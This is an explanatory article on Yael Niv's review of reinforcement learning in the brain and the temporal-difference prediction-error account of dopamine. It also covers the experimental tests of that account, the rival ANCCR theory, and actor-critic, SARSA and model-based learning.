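# Yael Niv's "Reinforcement learning in the brain" and the prediction-error account of dopamine

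## What is Niv's review, and how does temporal-difference learning work?

*Reinforcement learning in the brain*, by Yael Niv, is a review article about how animals and people learn from reward and how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, contributes to that learning. Niv works in Princeton University's psychology department and neuroscience institute. The Journal of Mathematical Psychology published the article online in February 2009 and in print that June. Parts of the text also appeared as a chapter in *Neuroeconomics: Decision Making and the Brain*, edited by Paul Glimcher and three colleagues.

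Reinforcement learning means learning from experience to predict reward and to choose actions that bring more of it. It is also the name of the branch of computer science that designs algorithms for doing this. To connect these algorithms to the brain, Niv used a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system can be studied at three levels: the problem it solves (computation), the procedure it follows (algorithm) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementation). For reward learning, the problem is to gain as much reward as possible over the long run. On Niv's account, the procedure is temporal-difference learning, and the parts are dopamine neurons and the brain regions they supply with dopamine. She calls reinforcement learning "almost unique" within neuroscience in tying all three levels together.

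A theory built this way starts with what a learner ought to do, then turns to what animals do. Niv thinks even a mismatch can be useful, since it may reveal a limit of the brain or show that the animal has a different goal from the one the modeller assumed. But these explanations also make it easy to defend the theory when its predictions fail. Niv puts weight on recordings from neurons because behaviour alone would rarely settle the matter, as quite different learning procedures can produce the same choices.

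Niv's central claim is that phasic dopamine, the brief bursts and pauses in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons, carries a temporal-difference reward prediction error. This error is a running measure of how much better or worse things have just turned out than the learner predicted. She also reports that brain scans of people show similar signals in the striatum, the main target of these neurons. The error may train both a store of predictions and a set of action tendencies, an arrangement that computer scientists call actor-critic. Animals also seem to have a separate way of choosing actions, by working out their consequences from a model of the world, and this may not need dopamine. The slowly changing background level of dopamine may set how vigorously an animal acts.

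### Learning from surprise

The theory grew out of experiments on conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. If a tone repeatedly comes before food, for example, the animal starts to salivate at the tone. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's own action brings the outcome, as when Edward Thorndike's cats learned by trial and error to get out of puzzle boxes. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* how Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking ruled out early researchers' assumption that any cue would become a signal for food if food followed it soon enough.

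Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a version of the experiment with food. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, followed by food. Afterwards the rat still treats the light as a sign of food but has learned nothing about the sound, even though food always followed it. This is because the rat already expected food when it saw the light, so the food was not a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the animal does learn about the new cue if the experimenter changes the amount of food when introducing it.

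In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula. Each cue has an associative strength V, and after each trial the strength of every cue present changes as follows:

V(cue) ← V(cue) + η × [λ − sum of V over all cues present]

λ is the worth of the actual outcome, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, η, sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update. This rule implies blocking. If the light has reached a strength of 1 and the food is worth 1, the prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound's strength stays at 0.

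The rule also predicted an effect that nobody had thought to check. If a light and a tone are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together with the usual food, the summed prediction is 2, the outcome is 1, and the error is −1. With η at 0.5, each cue's strength drops to 0.5, even though the animal has received food on every trial. Experiments later confirmed this loss, which is called over-expectation.

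Niv names two failings of the rule. One is that it can't explain second-order conditioning. If a tone already predicts juice and a light starts to come before the tone, animals come to value the light too. But under the rule, only outcomes such as juice, and not cues, can drive learning. If no juice follows, λ is 0 and the light gains no value. If juice does follow, the tone already predicts it, so the light still gains none. This gap is serious because much of life depends on second-order conditioning. People work for money, for example, which is worth having only for what it buys.

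The other failing is that the rule ignores timing within a trial. It treats each trial, as defined by the experimenter, as a single unit. The order of the tone and the food and the length of the gap between them matter a great deal to animals, but they make no difference to the formula.

### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and the computer scientist Andrew Barto got round both problems by changing what the learner predicts. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue predicts the outcome of the current trial. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the learner predicts all the reward still to come. It does so for each state, meaning the situation it takes itself to be in at a given moment. The value of a state is

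V(Sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where E means the average over what might happen, rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One can read γ as a constant interest rate, or as the chance that the situation will still be going on a moment from now.

Everything after the first term in that sum is γ times the same sum begun one step later. So the value of a state must agree with the value of the state that follows it:

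V(Sₜ) = E[rₜ + γV(Sₜ₊₁)]

The agreement holds only when the values are right. While they are wrong, the two sides differ, and the gap shows which way to correct them. Computing the average exactly would require knowing how likely each reward and each next state is, and a rat in a new maze does not know that. But the rat does get samples: it finds some reward or none, and it ends up somewhere. Putting the sample in place of the average gives the TD error and the learning rule that goes with it:

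δₜ = rₜ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + ηδₜ

The prediction error is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. A single sample can be misleading, but over many visits the values converge on the correct ones if the learning rate gradually shrinks.

This procedure is odd in that the learner corrects one estimate using another, V(Sₜ₊₁), but it lets the learner update its predictions without waiting for later rewards. Otherwise, as Schultz and colleagues point out, an animal would have to hold its predictions in memory until all the rewards had arrived before it could find out which ones to change.

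Temporal-difference learning fixes both failings of the older rule. Its formula includes the value of the next state as well as the reward, so the arrival of a tone that predicts juice can drive learning just as juice does. It also accounts for time, because each moment after a cue can count as a state with its own value.

### A worked example

Suppose a tone arrives at unpredictable moments, followed by a short wait and then a reward of 1. The states are the baseline before the tone, the tone itself and the wait. Let γ be 1 and η be 0.5, with all values starting at 0. As a simplification, the example keeps the baseline's value at 0, because nothing in the baseline predicts when the tone will come.

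On trial 1 the reward is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the wait rises by half of that, to 0.5. On trial 2 the move from tone to wait produces an error for the first time, because the wait is now worth 0.5 and the tone is still worth 0. This error raises the tone's value to 0.25, so the tone's arrival first produces an error on trial 3.

| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to wait | Error at reward | Value of cue afterwards | Value of wait afterwards |
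|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

After enough trials, the tone and the wait both reach a value of 1. The tone's arrival then gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1, and the reward's arrival gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the reward does not come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The error at the tone does not fade, because the learner cannot predict when the tone will come. If a light always came a fixed time before the tone, the error would move back to the light.

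Niv shows a simulation of the same kind, with juice two seconds after a tone and a separate value for every time step in between. She cautions that the error's path back from reward to cue (the middle of the table) depends on how the algorithm represents the time between them. Other representations give different paths but the same end state. Nobody knew which representation the brain used, if any. Schultz and colleagues chose theirs for simplicity and wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about this.

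### What the monkeys' neurons did

For years before these ideas reached neuroscience, many researchers thought, with good reason, that dopamine was the brain's reward signal. Amphetamine and cocaine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food or sex, and animals on dopamine-blocking drugs are slower to learn to press for food. Roy Wise went further and proposed that these drugs take away the pleasure of reward. Affective neuroscientists have since mostly given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, although addiction researchers still sometimes write as if it did.

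Wolfram Schultz's group at the University of Fribourg recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys and found activity that did not look like a reward signal. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) summarises one of the experiments. In one version of the task, a monkey chose when to reach into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple. More than 80% of the neurons fired a burst when its hand touched food, but they did not respond to the arm movement or to the touch of a bare wire. In another version, which the animals had learned first, the box's door opened as the signal to reach. In that version, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened, and they did not respond to the touch of the food.

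A later study covers learning most fully. Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, trained two monkeys on a series of tasks in which a small light showed which of two levers to touch. Apple juice came half a second after a correct touch. While the monkeys were learning, 25% of 76 neurons responded to the juice. Once they had mastered a task, only 9% of 163 did. During learning, 56% of neurons responded to the instruction light, the earliest sign of a coming reward, and 44% did afterwards. When a monkey chose the wrong lever and got no juice, firing could drop below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come.

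These are the three results of the worked example: a response to unpredicted reward that moves to the cue, no response to predicted reward, and a dip when the reward fails to arrive. The response to the juice faded as the monkeys learned and began to reach and lick in anticipation. If it had signaled reward itself, it should have lasted as long as they kept earning juice.

Responses to a second light, the signal to move, provide further evidence. In one task, this light came exactly one second after the instruction light, and trained monkeys' neurons did not respond to it. In another, the gap varied randomly between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, and the neurons did respond. The second light predicted juice equally well in both tasks, but the monkeys could predict exactly when the light would appear only in the first.

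The fit was looser than the textbook picture suggests. Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that each type of response occurs in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons, well above the 25% that responded to juice during learning in 1993. The monkeys in the 1993 study already knew a simpler task with the same reward, so the juice may never have surprised them much. The comparison is also slightly inexact because Niv's simulation is of Pavlovian conditioning, while the monkeys had to act for their juice, and the missing rewards in these recordings resulted from the monkeys' mistakes.

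In 1993 Schultz and colleagues thought these neurons took part in basic processes of attention and motivation, and did not interpret their activity as a prediction error. They also argued against a role in expecting reward, because no neuron stayed active through the delay between the instruction and the signal to move. The TD account explains this lack of sustained activity. During the wait in the worked example, the value stays high but the error is zero, because nothing new has happened. A neuron that carried the error would therefore fire at the cue and then go quiet, as these did.

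### The hypothesis of 1996 and 1997

Several theorists, including Barto, noticed the resemblance in the mid-1990s, and Montague and colleagues used it to build a model of the circuit. In their model, a dopamine neuron adds two kinds of input, one signalling reward and the other signalling how much the cortex's prediction of reward has changed since the last moment. Firing above the neuron's resting rate represents a positive error, and firing below it represents a negative one. The neuron sends this error signal widely, and the signal adjusts connections that were active just before it arrived, so that the next prediction is better.

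A year later, Schultz and colleagues compared the theory with the recordings in *Science*. They also made testable predictions: after training with two lights in sequence and then reward, the neurons would respond only to the first light, and leaving out the second would cause a pause at the moment it was due. They acknowledged that a single number does not identify which reward was better than predicted, so an animal with no other information might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

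At this stage, the case for the prediction-error account rested on a resemblance that theorists had noticed after the fact, in recordings from experiments with other aims. But the resemblance was striking, and one equation replaced what Niv describes as a handful of separate functions for different dopamine responses. Researchers later tested the account more strictly, first quantitatively and then by switching the neurons on and off.

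### How the review was received

In June 2009, Niv presented the material in a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Montreal. The outline of the tutorial, *The Neuroscience of Reinforcement Learning* (Niv, 2009), follows the review closely, adds a part on risk, and lists the review first among its sources. Niv assumed that the audience knew reinforcement learning but did not assume any knowledge of neuroscience. In her slides, she told them that their field had transformed the study of learning in the brain and that few of them knew it. She said they should take pride in this and then ask what neuroscience could do for them.

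A folder of course readings at the University of California, Irvine, includes a copy of Niv's review, and a computer-science reading list at the University of Texas lists it under general reinforcement learning. Ludvig, Bellemare and Pearson's *A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* includes it among seven "good reviews and perspectives" on the subject.

That praise is for a clear survey, and is easily confused with the much stronger praise for the idea at its centre. Dudhabhate and Costa call the dopamine hypothesis "one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience", but they identify the 1997 paper as the landmark. Ludvig and colleagues and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society trace the discovery to the papers of 1996 and 1997, and Niv herself attributes the hypothesis to Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski. The review also includes accounts she had developed with Nathaniel Daw and Peter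 Dayan a few years before, of how the brain might choose between habit and planning and how background dopamine might set the pace of behaviour.

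## Do dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error?

Schultz's recordings showed that dopamine neurons respond to rewards the animal has not predicted. A stricter test is whether the size of the response depends on past rewards as the theory requires. A learner that corrects half of each error predicts half the last reward, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The response should therefore be larger when the current reward is larger and smaller when earlier rewards were larger, with the most recent of those earlier rewards having the most effect.

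Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, looked for this pattern in monkeys. The monkeys had to move their eyes to a target within a hidden time window, and they got more to drink if they moved later in the window. Every hundred trials or so, the experimenters shifted the window without warning, so the rewards kept changing. For each of 50 neurons, they used regression to find which weights on the current reward and the ten before it best matched the neuron's firing, without requiring the weights to follow any particular pattern.

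Bayer and Glimcher found that reward history affected the firing of 44 neurons. In their pooled data, the current reward had a large positive weight, and the six or seven rewards before it had negative weights that faded roughly exponentially, as the theory requires. These weights accounted for only 21% of the variation in firing, and the fit held only when rewards were better than predicted. When a reward was much worse than predicted, the neurons fell silent regardless of the size of the shortfall. They fire only about five times a second at rest, so they have little room to signal a negative error by firing less. Niv cites a later analysis from the same laboratory as evidence that the neurons do signal missing rewards.

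Niv also reports that the neurons respond more to a cue when it predicts a larger or more probable reward, and less when the reward is further off. The evidence on delay came from Roesch and colleagues (2007), who recorded from 19 neurons in rats. An odour signalled that a reward would come after a delay of 0.5 to 7 seconds, and the neurons responded to the odour with smaller bursts when the delay was longer. Discounting has this effect, since with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.95 if it is half a second away and 0.48 if it is seven seconds away.

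On this and similar evidence, Niv concluded that no other theory had "as convincing and multidirectional experimental support". One rival was Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory that dopamine makes animals want rewards without making them like the rewards more. Niv attaches their term for this, incentive salience, to Peter Redgrave and colleagues, who had instead proposed that dopamine bursts mark striking, unexpected events of any kind. Fiorillo and colleagues (2003) had suggested that dopamine signals uncertainty about reward.

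Niv offered her verdict as a personal opinion and did not argue it in detail. She thought it unsatisfactory to compare a precise theory with qualitative ones, and was not sure that all the rival theories differed from hers. Her point about precision is fair, but most of the evidence for her theory was correlational, and a signal can resemble a prediction error without causing the animal to learn. In Bayer and Glimcher's experiment, the size of the error had no systematic relation to how the monkey changed its timing on the next trial.

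### Switching the neurons on and off

Optogenetics made a more direct test possible. Researchers genetically modify chosen neurons to make them sensitive to light, then switch them on or off through an optical fibre. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used this method to study blocking in rats. According to *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, stimulating dopamine neurons unblocked the learning, with the artificial burst replacing the missing surprise.

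Chang and colleagues (2016) found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the time of reward had the same effect as a negative prediction error. In 2018 they reported that brief pauses in firing, though not prolonged ones, could turn a cue into a signal that no reward was coming. These results are hard to explain if the dopamine burst only made the rats pay more attention, because a pause might then slow learning but should not reverse it.

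The burst at a cue is harder to interpret. When a cue appears unexpectedly, the error is almost the same size as the cue's value, so the burst could be the prediction itself. Silencing the burst can distinguish the two possibilities. If the burst is the prediction, silencing it should disrupt blocking, because the food would be surprising again and the rat should learn about the new cue. If the burst is an error, silencing it should leave blocking intact but prevent second-order conditioning, because an earlier cue gains value only through the error at the later one. Maes and colleagues (2020) silenced dopamine neurons at the start of a cue. Second-order conditioning failed and blocking remained intact, as the TD account predicts.

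### Why does dopamine ramp up?

Fiorillo and colleagues based their uncertainty theory on a slow rise in firing before an uncertain reward. Niv, Michael Duff and Peter Dayan argued in 2005 that this ramp was an artefact of averaging across trials. If a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time, its value is 0.5. The error is +0.5 when the reward comes and −0.5 when it does not, which averages to zero. But neurons have little room to fire below their resting rate. If the dip in firing is only a fifth as large as the burst, the average becomes (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Over later trials, learning carries both kinds of error back to earlier moments, a fraction at a time. The same imbalance appears at those moments and shrinks with distance from the reward. The average therefore slopes upward even if no single trial contains a ramp.

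The averaging explanation depends on the reward being uncertain. In 2013 Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum ramps up as animals approach a distant reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe that reward as fully predicted, which would leave few positive and negative errors to average. Averaging therefore does not readily explain these ramps, though it may well explain Fiorillo's.

Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value, which rises as a reward gets closer. Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this by "teleporting" mice along a virtual-reality track. If dopamine signalled value, a jump towards the reward should raise it and keep it higher. If it signalled error, the jump should produce a brief burst, because value changes suddenly and then returns to its usual course. Naoshige Uchida, whose group ran the experiment, reports in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory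 of dopamine replace the classic model?* that forward jumps caused brief increases in dopamine and backward jumps caused brief decreases.

That still doesn't explain why there is any error on a familiar track. One answer is that value climbs steeply near the goal. If successive places have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, then without discounting the errors between them are 1, 2 and 4, which form a ramp. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* that learning should remove the ramp. Each late error raises the value of the place before it, so the errors should shrink over time. Keeping the ramp stable requires another mechanism that keeps correcting the values.

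A newer explanation has two systems supplying the values. A rat that knows the layout of a maze can work out how close it is to food long before its stored values have caught up. Suppose the brain includes these worked-out values when it estimates the next state, but subtracts only the stored value of the current one:

δ = reward + γ × (blend of worked-out and stored value of next state) − stored value of current state

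If the stored values are still 0, the worked-out values of the next three places are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the two kinds of value are weighted equally, then the errors without discounting are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The ramp fades as the stored values catch up. Guru and colleagues (2020) found that ramps in mice running along a track appeared within a few runs, shrank with long training and returned when the rewards at the two ends changed. This account answers Namboodiri's objection about stability, but it makes the theory more complicated. It also implies that blocking the route by which worked-out values reach the dopamine neurons, probably from the frontal cortex, should abolish ramps.

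### Looking back for causes

Namboodiri's group had already proposed replacing the prediction-error theory. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that animals learn mainly by looking back after an important event to work out what came before it. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

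Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) set out its first steps as equations in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades. The animal keeps one running average of the trace's strength when rewards arrive and another of its strength at all times. The difference between the two averages shows whether the cue precedes reward more often than chance. If a tone's trace averages 0.6 at rewards and 0.1 overall, the difference is 0.5. For a noise unrelated to reward, the two averages would be about equal.

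This backward measure is the share of rewards that come after the tone. To predict reward, the animal needs the forward measure, the share of tones that lead to reward, which it can get from Bayes' rule. If 90% of rewards come after a tone, but tones are twice as common as rewards, then 45% of tones lead to reward. The model combines the two measures into a net contingency. Once this passes a threshold, the animal treats the tone as a cause of reward. The tone then becomes an important event too, and the animal starts looking for its causes. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning. The signal is adjusted for what the animal already knows, so the response to a cue falls once the animal has learned what causes it.

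In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking, over-expectation and the larger responses to cues for larger or likelier rewards. Much of the evidence in Niv's review therefore fits both theories. Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which they expected the theories to make different predictions, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

The simplest experiment used mice that had never taken part in one before. They received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. In TD learning, the first drops should cause the largest error, and the dopamine response should then fall a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. In ANCCR, the response should start low and grow. The response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to need time to discover that sugar was good. This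 is a serious problem for the standard account, because a completely unpredicted reward should cause the largest possible prediction error.

In another test, mice first learned that a sound came three seconds before sugar, and the experimenters then extended the delay to nine seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. Discounting should have reduced the response, as it seemed to in Roesch's rats. Under ANCCR, the response changes little because nine seconds is still short compared with the time between trials.

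In a third test, two cues came in sequence before the reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. They calculated that TD learning would fail and that the first cue would come to trigger a dip in dopamine. Instead, every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger a rise. This appears to conflict with Maes's finding, but in that experiment the new cue led only to another cue, with no reward. Jeong's mice did get a reward, so they could have linked the first cue to it directly. Some versions of TD learning might also allow this, because they let an error update several earlier states at once.

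### A clock for every cue

Jeong and colleagues object more broadly to how TD models handle time. These models usually have a separate state for each moment after a cue, so the brain would need something like a separate clock for each cue. A chain of states fine enough to time a few seconds would also have to be enormously long to cover several minutes.

Repeated cues are also a problem for the standard model. In one of the eleven tests, a short sound always led to sugar about three seconds later, but sometimes the sound came again before the first sugar arrived. In the model, the second sound restarts the chain, as though the sugar had been delayed, so dopamine should dip. Instead, dopamine rose, though less than usual.

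Niv had raised a related problem in 2009. Animals time intervals badly, and their errors grow in proportion to the interval. An animal that is typically off by two seconds in ten will be off by twelve in sixty. In simple TD models, even slight timing noise ruins the predictions and produces large prediction errors at the reward, even after thorough training. Yet dopamine neurons pause at quite precise moments. Niv thought the problem could probably be solved by models in which a state can last for a variable time, which don't need a new state at every tick. She therefore already expected the version that fares worst in Jeong's tests to need replacing.

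### Can any result count against TD learning?

Uchida makes a similar defence in The Transmitter. He argues that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of TD learning, and that ANCCR has failures of its own. When a reward fails to arrive, dopamine dips further if the reward had a 90% chance of coming than if it had a 10% chance. ANCCR reproduces this only with extra, untested assumptions. Jeong's group also reported that ANCCR could reproduce the results of the teleport experiment, but Uchida's group examined the signals that the published code generates and found that they did not match those results.

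*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the theories in a new experiment. Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue came before them. ANCCR should predict a decline in both cases, because in both the original cue no longer came before every reward.

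TD learning can explain the result if the wait between trials has its own value. Unannounced rewards make the wait more valuable, so the cue is less of an improvement when it arrives. The details depend on how the mouse represents the wait. One approach uses belief states, which are the animal's estimates of how likely it is to be in each of several hidden states. During a silent wait, for example, a mouse cannot observe whether the next trial is about to begin, so it estimates how likely that is and predicts reward by averaging over the possibilities.

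*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a defence of ANCCR, offers another explanation. The mouse may come to treat two cues that lead to the same reward as one cue. Every cued reward would then still follow that cue, which would preserve the original association. This is plausible, but it makes ANCCR fit the result by adding an assumption about what the mouse treats as the same, much as TD's defenders add assumptions about states.

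Namboodiri thinks the problem is worse for TD learning. In The Transmitter, he argues that TD learning is a family of models whose states researchers can choose freely, so some version can fit almost any result. If each success counts for the whole family but each failure counts only against one version, no experiment can refute the theory. He says colleagues have told him to treat it as a tool for thinking. His criticism is serious, but researchers can still test the features that all versions share, such as the error's dependence on the change in value from one moment to the next.

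In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), Campbell, Ra, Uchida and colleagues tested this feature without having to guess which states a mouse uses. They first trained mice to associate an odour with light stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a natural reward. Over time, dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the stimulation was omitted. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors became more active after the odour and stayed active while the mice waited for the stimulation, as a value signal should.

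The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady trains of pulses and gradual ramps. In effect, they set the value signal themselves. Dopamine rose when stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. The rise was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit other cells and connect directly to the region that contains the dopamine neurons.

During steady stimulation, dopamine stayed a little below its baseline. A signal that tracked only the rate of change would return to baseline. In TD learning, by contrast, if value stays at V and there is no reward, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. Campbell and colleagues used these responses to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward loses nearly half its value with each second of delay. Earlier experiments with mice had given estimates of 0.56 and about 0.9.

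They also tested natural rewards, using a drug to silence this part of the striatum. Dopamine neurons then responded much more strongly to water that an odour had predicted, but no more strongly to unpredicted water. Without the striatal signal, they responded to the predicted water as though the mouse had not expected it.

Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the research, says in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed the animals' choices. Namboodiri accepts that the circuit computes a temporal difference, but says this does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the value of the current state with that of the previous one. If he is right, the theories disagree less about the subtraction than about whether the striatum supplies it with a forecast of future reward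 or a measure of what causes what. Artificially stimulating the D1 neurons cannot settle that, because the researchers supplied the signal themselves.

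## Does the brain learn actions as the algorithms do?

An animal needs more than accurate predictions to get food. A rat that reaches a dead end in a maze needs to know which earlier turn was the mistake, and it may have made that turn long before. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

One way round it is to choose whichever action leads to the state with the highest value, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did in 1959. That requires knowing where each action leads. The rules of checkers supply this knowledge, but a rat in a new maze doesn't have it. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson showed that two simple units could manage without it, and these became the actor-critic design. The critic learns the value of each state by TD learning. The actor holds the policy, meaning how strongly the learner favours each action in each state. After every action, the TD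 error δ that corrects the critic's values also corrects the actor's policy:

π(Sₜ, aₜ) ← π(Sₜ, aₜ) + η′δₜ

Here π(Sₜ, aₜ) is the tendency to take action a in state S, and η′ is the actor's own learning rate. Niv writes π as a probability, but modellers usually store a preference and convert it to a probability, because probabilities have to add up to 1.

Suppose a junction in the maze has a value of 0.5, the left corridor 0.8 and the right corridor 0.2. Without discounting, turning left produces an error of 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and turning right produces −0.3. The rat becomes more likely to turn left, although it has not yet found any food. However, the actor is not guaranteed, in general, to reach the best policy with this method.

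### Actor and critic in the striatum

Niv's review places the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area would train predictions in the ventral striatum and frontal cortex. Neurons in the neighbouring substantia nigra would send a similar error to the dorsal striatum to train actions.

The main human evidence came from O'Doherty and colleagues (2004), who used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In such studies, researchers calculate the TD error a learner should have at each moment of a task, then search the brain for a signal that rises and falls with it. When people passively watched cues that predicted reward, the error appeared only in the ventral striatum. When they had to choose actions to get the reward, it also appeared in the dorsolateral striatum.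 An actor-critic model predicts this pattern, but an error signal in a region doesn't show that the region uses it to change behaviour. Pessiglione and colleagues (2006) came closer to showing a cause by finding that drugs that raised or blocked dopamine's effects changed both the striatal signal and people's learning.

Niv warns that these scans can't isolate dopamine from the striatum's other inputs, and that value and error are hard to tell apart when a cue appears. If the baseline is worth 0.1 and three cues are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Brain activity that tracks the values therefore tracks the errors equally well. Value and error differ during the wait for the reward, but fMRI blurs events only seconds apart, so some signals that these studies report as errors may be values.

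Lesion studies raise a more basic doubt about the critic's location. *Model-based predictions for dopamine* (Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, 2018), a later review with Niv as senior author, describes rats with damage to the ventral striatum. Their dopamine neurons no longer responded to rewards that came at the wrong time, but still signalled errors when the amount was wrong. If the ventral striatum held all the critic's values, both kinds of error signal should have been impaired. The result is also hard to reconcile with Campbell and colleagues' finding that mice responded to predicted water as a surprise once a drug had silenced the nucleus accumbens. A lesion is permanent, however, so other regions may have had time to take over the damaged area's role.

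The case for an actor in the dorsal striatum has grown stronger. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that both natural and artificially induced dopamine fluctuations in the dorsolateral striatum influence which movements mice use, and in what order, as they explore without being rewarded. The researchers could model this behaviour as an attempt to obtain more dopamine, but they used Q-learning, which has no separate actor.

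### The chosen action or the best one?

Q-learning belongs to a family of methods that learn the value of each action in each state, written Q(S, a), instead of a value for the state and a separate policy. The learner then simply takes the action with the highest value. Its error depends on what it assumes about the next action. In a method called SARSA, the error uses the action the learner actually chooses next:

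δₜ = rₜ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, aₜ)

Q-learning replaces Q(Sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) with the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the learner takes it.

These differences matter when an animal suddenly faces a choice. Suppose one option is worth 0.75 and the other 0.25, the animal picks the better one 80% of the time, and the baseline is worth 0. An actor-critic learner assigns a single value to the whole situation, 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

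| Method | Error if the animal will pick the better option | Error if it will pick the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SARSA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Morris and colleagues (2006) gave monkeys occasional choices between cues that predicted reward with different probabilities. Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra responded according to the cue the monkey was going to choose, even though it could not show its choice until seconds later. This fits SARSA. Roesch and colleagues, whose work on delays supported discounting, recorded from the ventral tegmental area in rats and found that the response matched the better option, which fits Q-learning. (An earlier passage of Niv's review has the two results the wrong way round.)

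A plain actor-critic predicts neither result. Niv left open whether the brain uses some other method or a version of actor-critic that includes action values. The experiments differed in species, brain region, task and amount of training, so they don't settle the choice between SARSA and Q-learning either. To reconcile the results, Niv suggested that the neurons use whatever information is available at each moment. They would respond to the options on offer before the animal decides, and to the chosen option afterwards.

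### Habits and plans

All these methods are model-free, because they store the results of past experience without recording what each action leads to. Psychologists can test whether an animal knows more than that by making the outcome unattractive. In a typical outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food and later, away from the lever, becomes ill after eating that food. The experimenter then returns it to the lever but gives no food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. The rat should press less if it works out what the lever produces, but keep pressing if it relies on a stored value, since nothing has yet corrected that value.

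After moderate training, rats usually press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers, but after a great deal of training they often keep pressing. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour habitual. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that goal-directed behaviour comes from model-based control and habits come from model-free control. They also proposed that when the two favour different actions, the brain follows the system whose estimates are less uncertain.

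Model-free values take little computation to use but become reliable only after a lot of experience. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but it takes time and effort, and its uncertainty grows with each step the animal has to imagine. If a rat is 90% sure of each step, it can be only 59% sure of a chain of five. The theory therefore predicts that animals will plan early in training or when there are several actions and outcomes to learn about, and will rely on habit after long practice or when the plan would be long.

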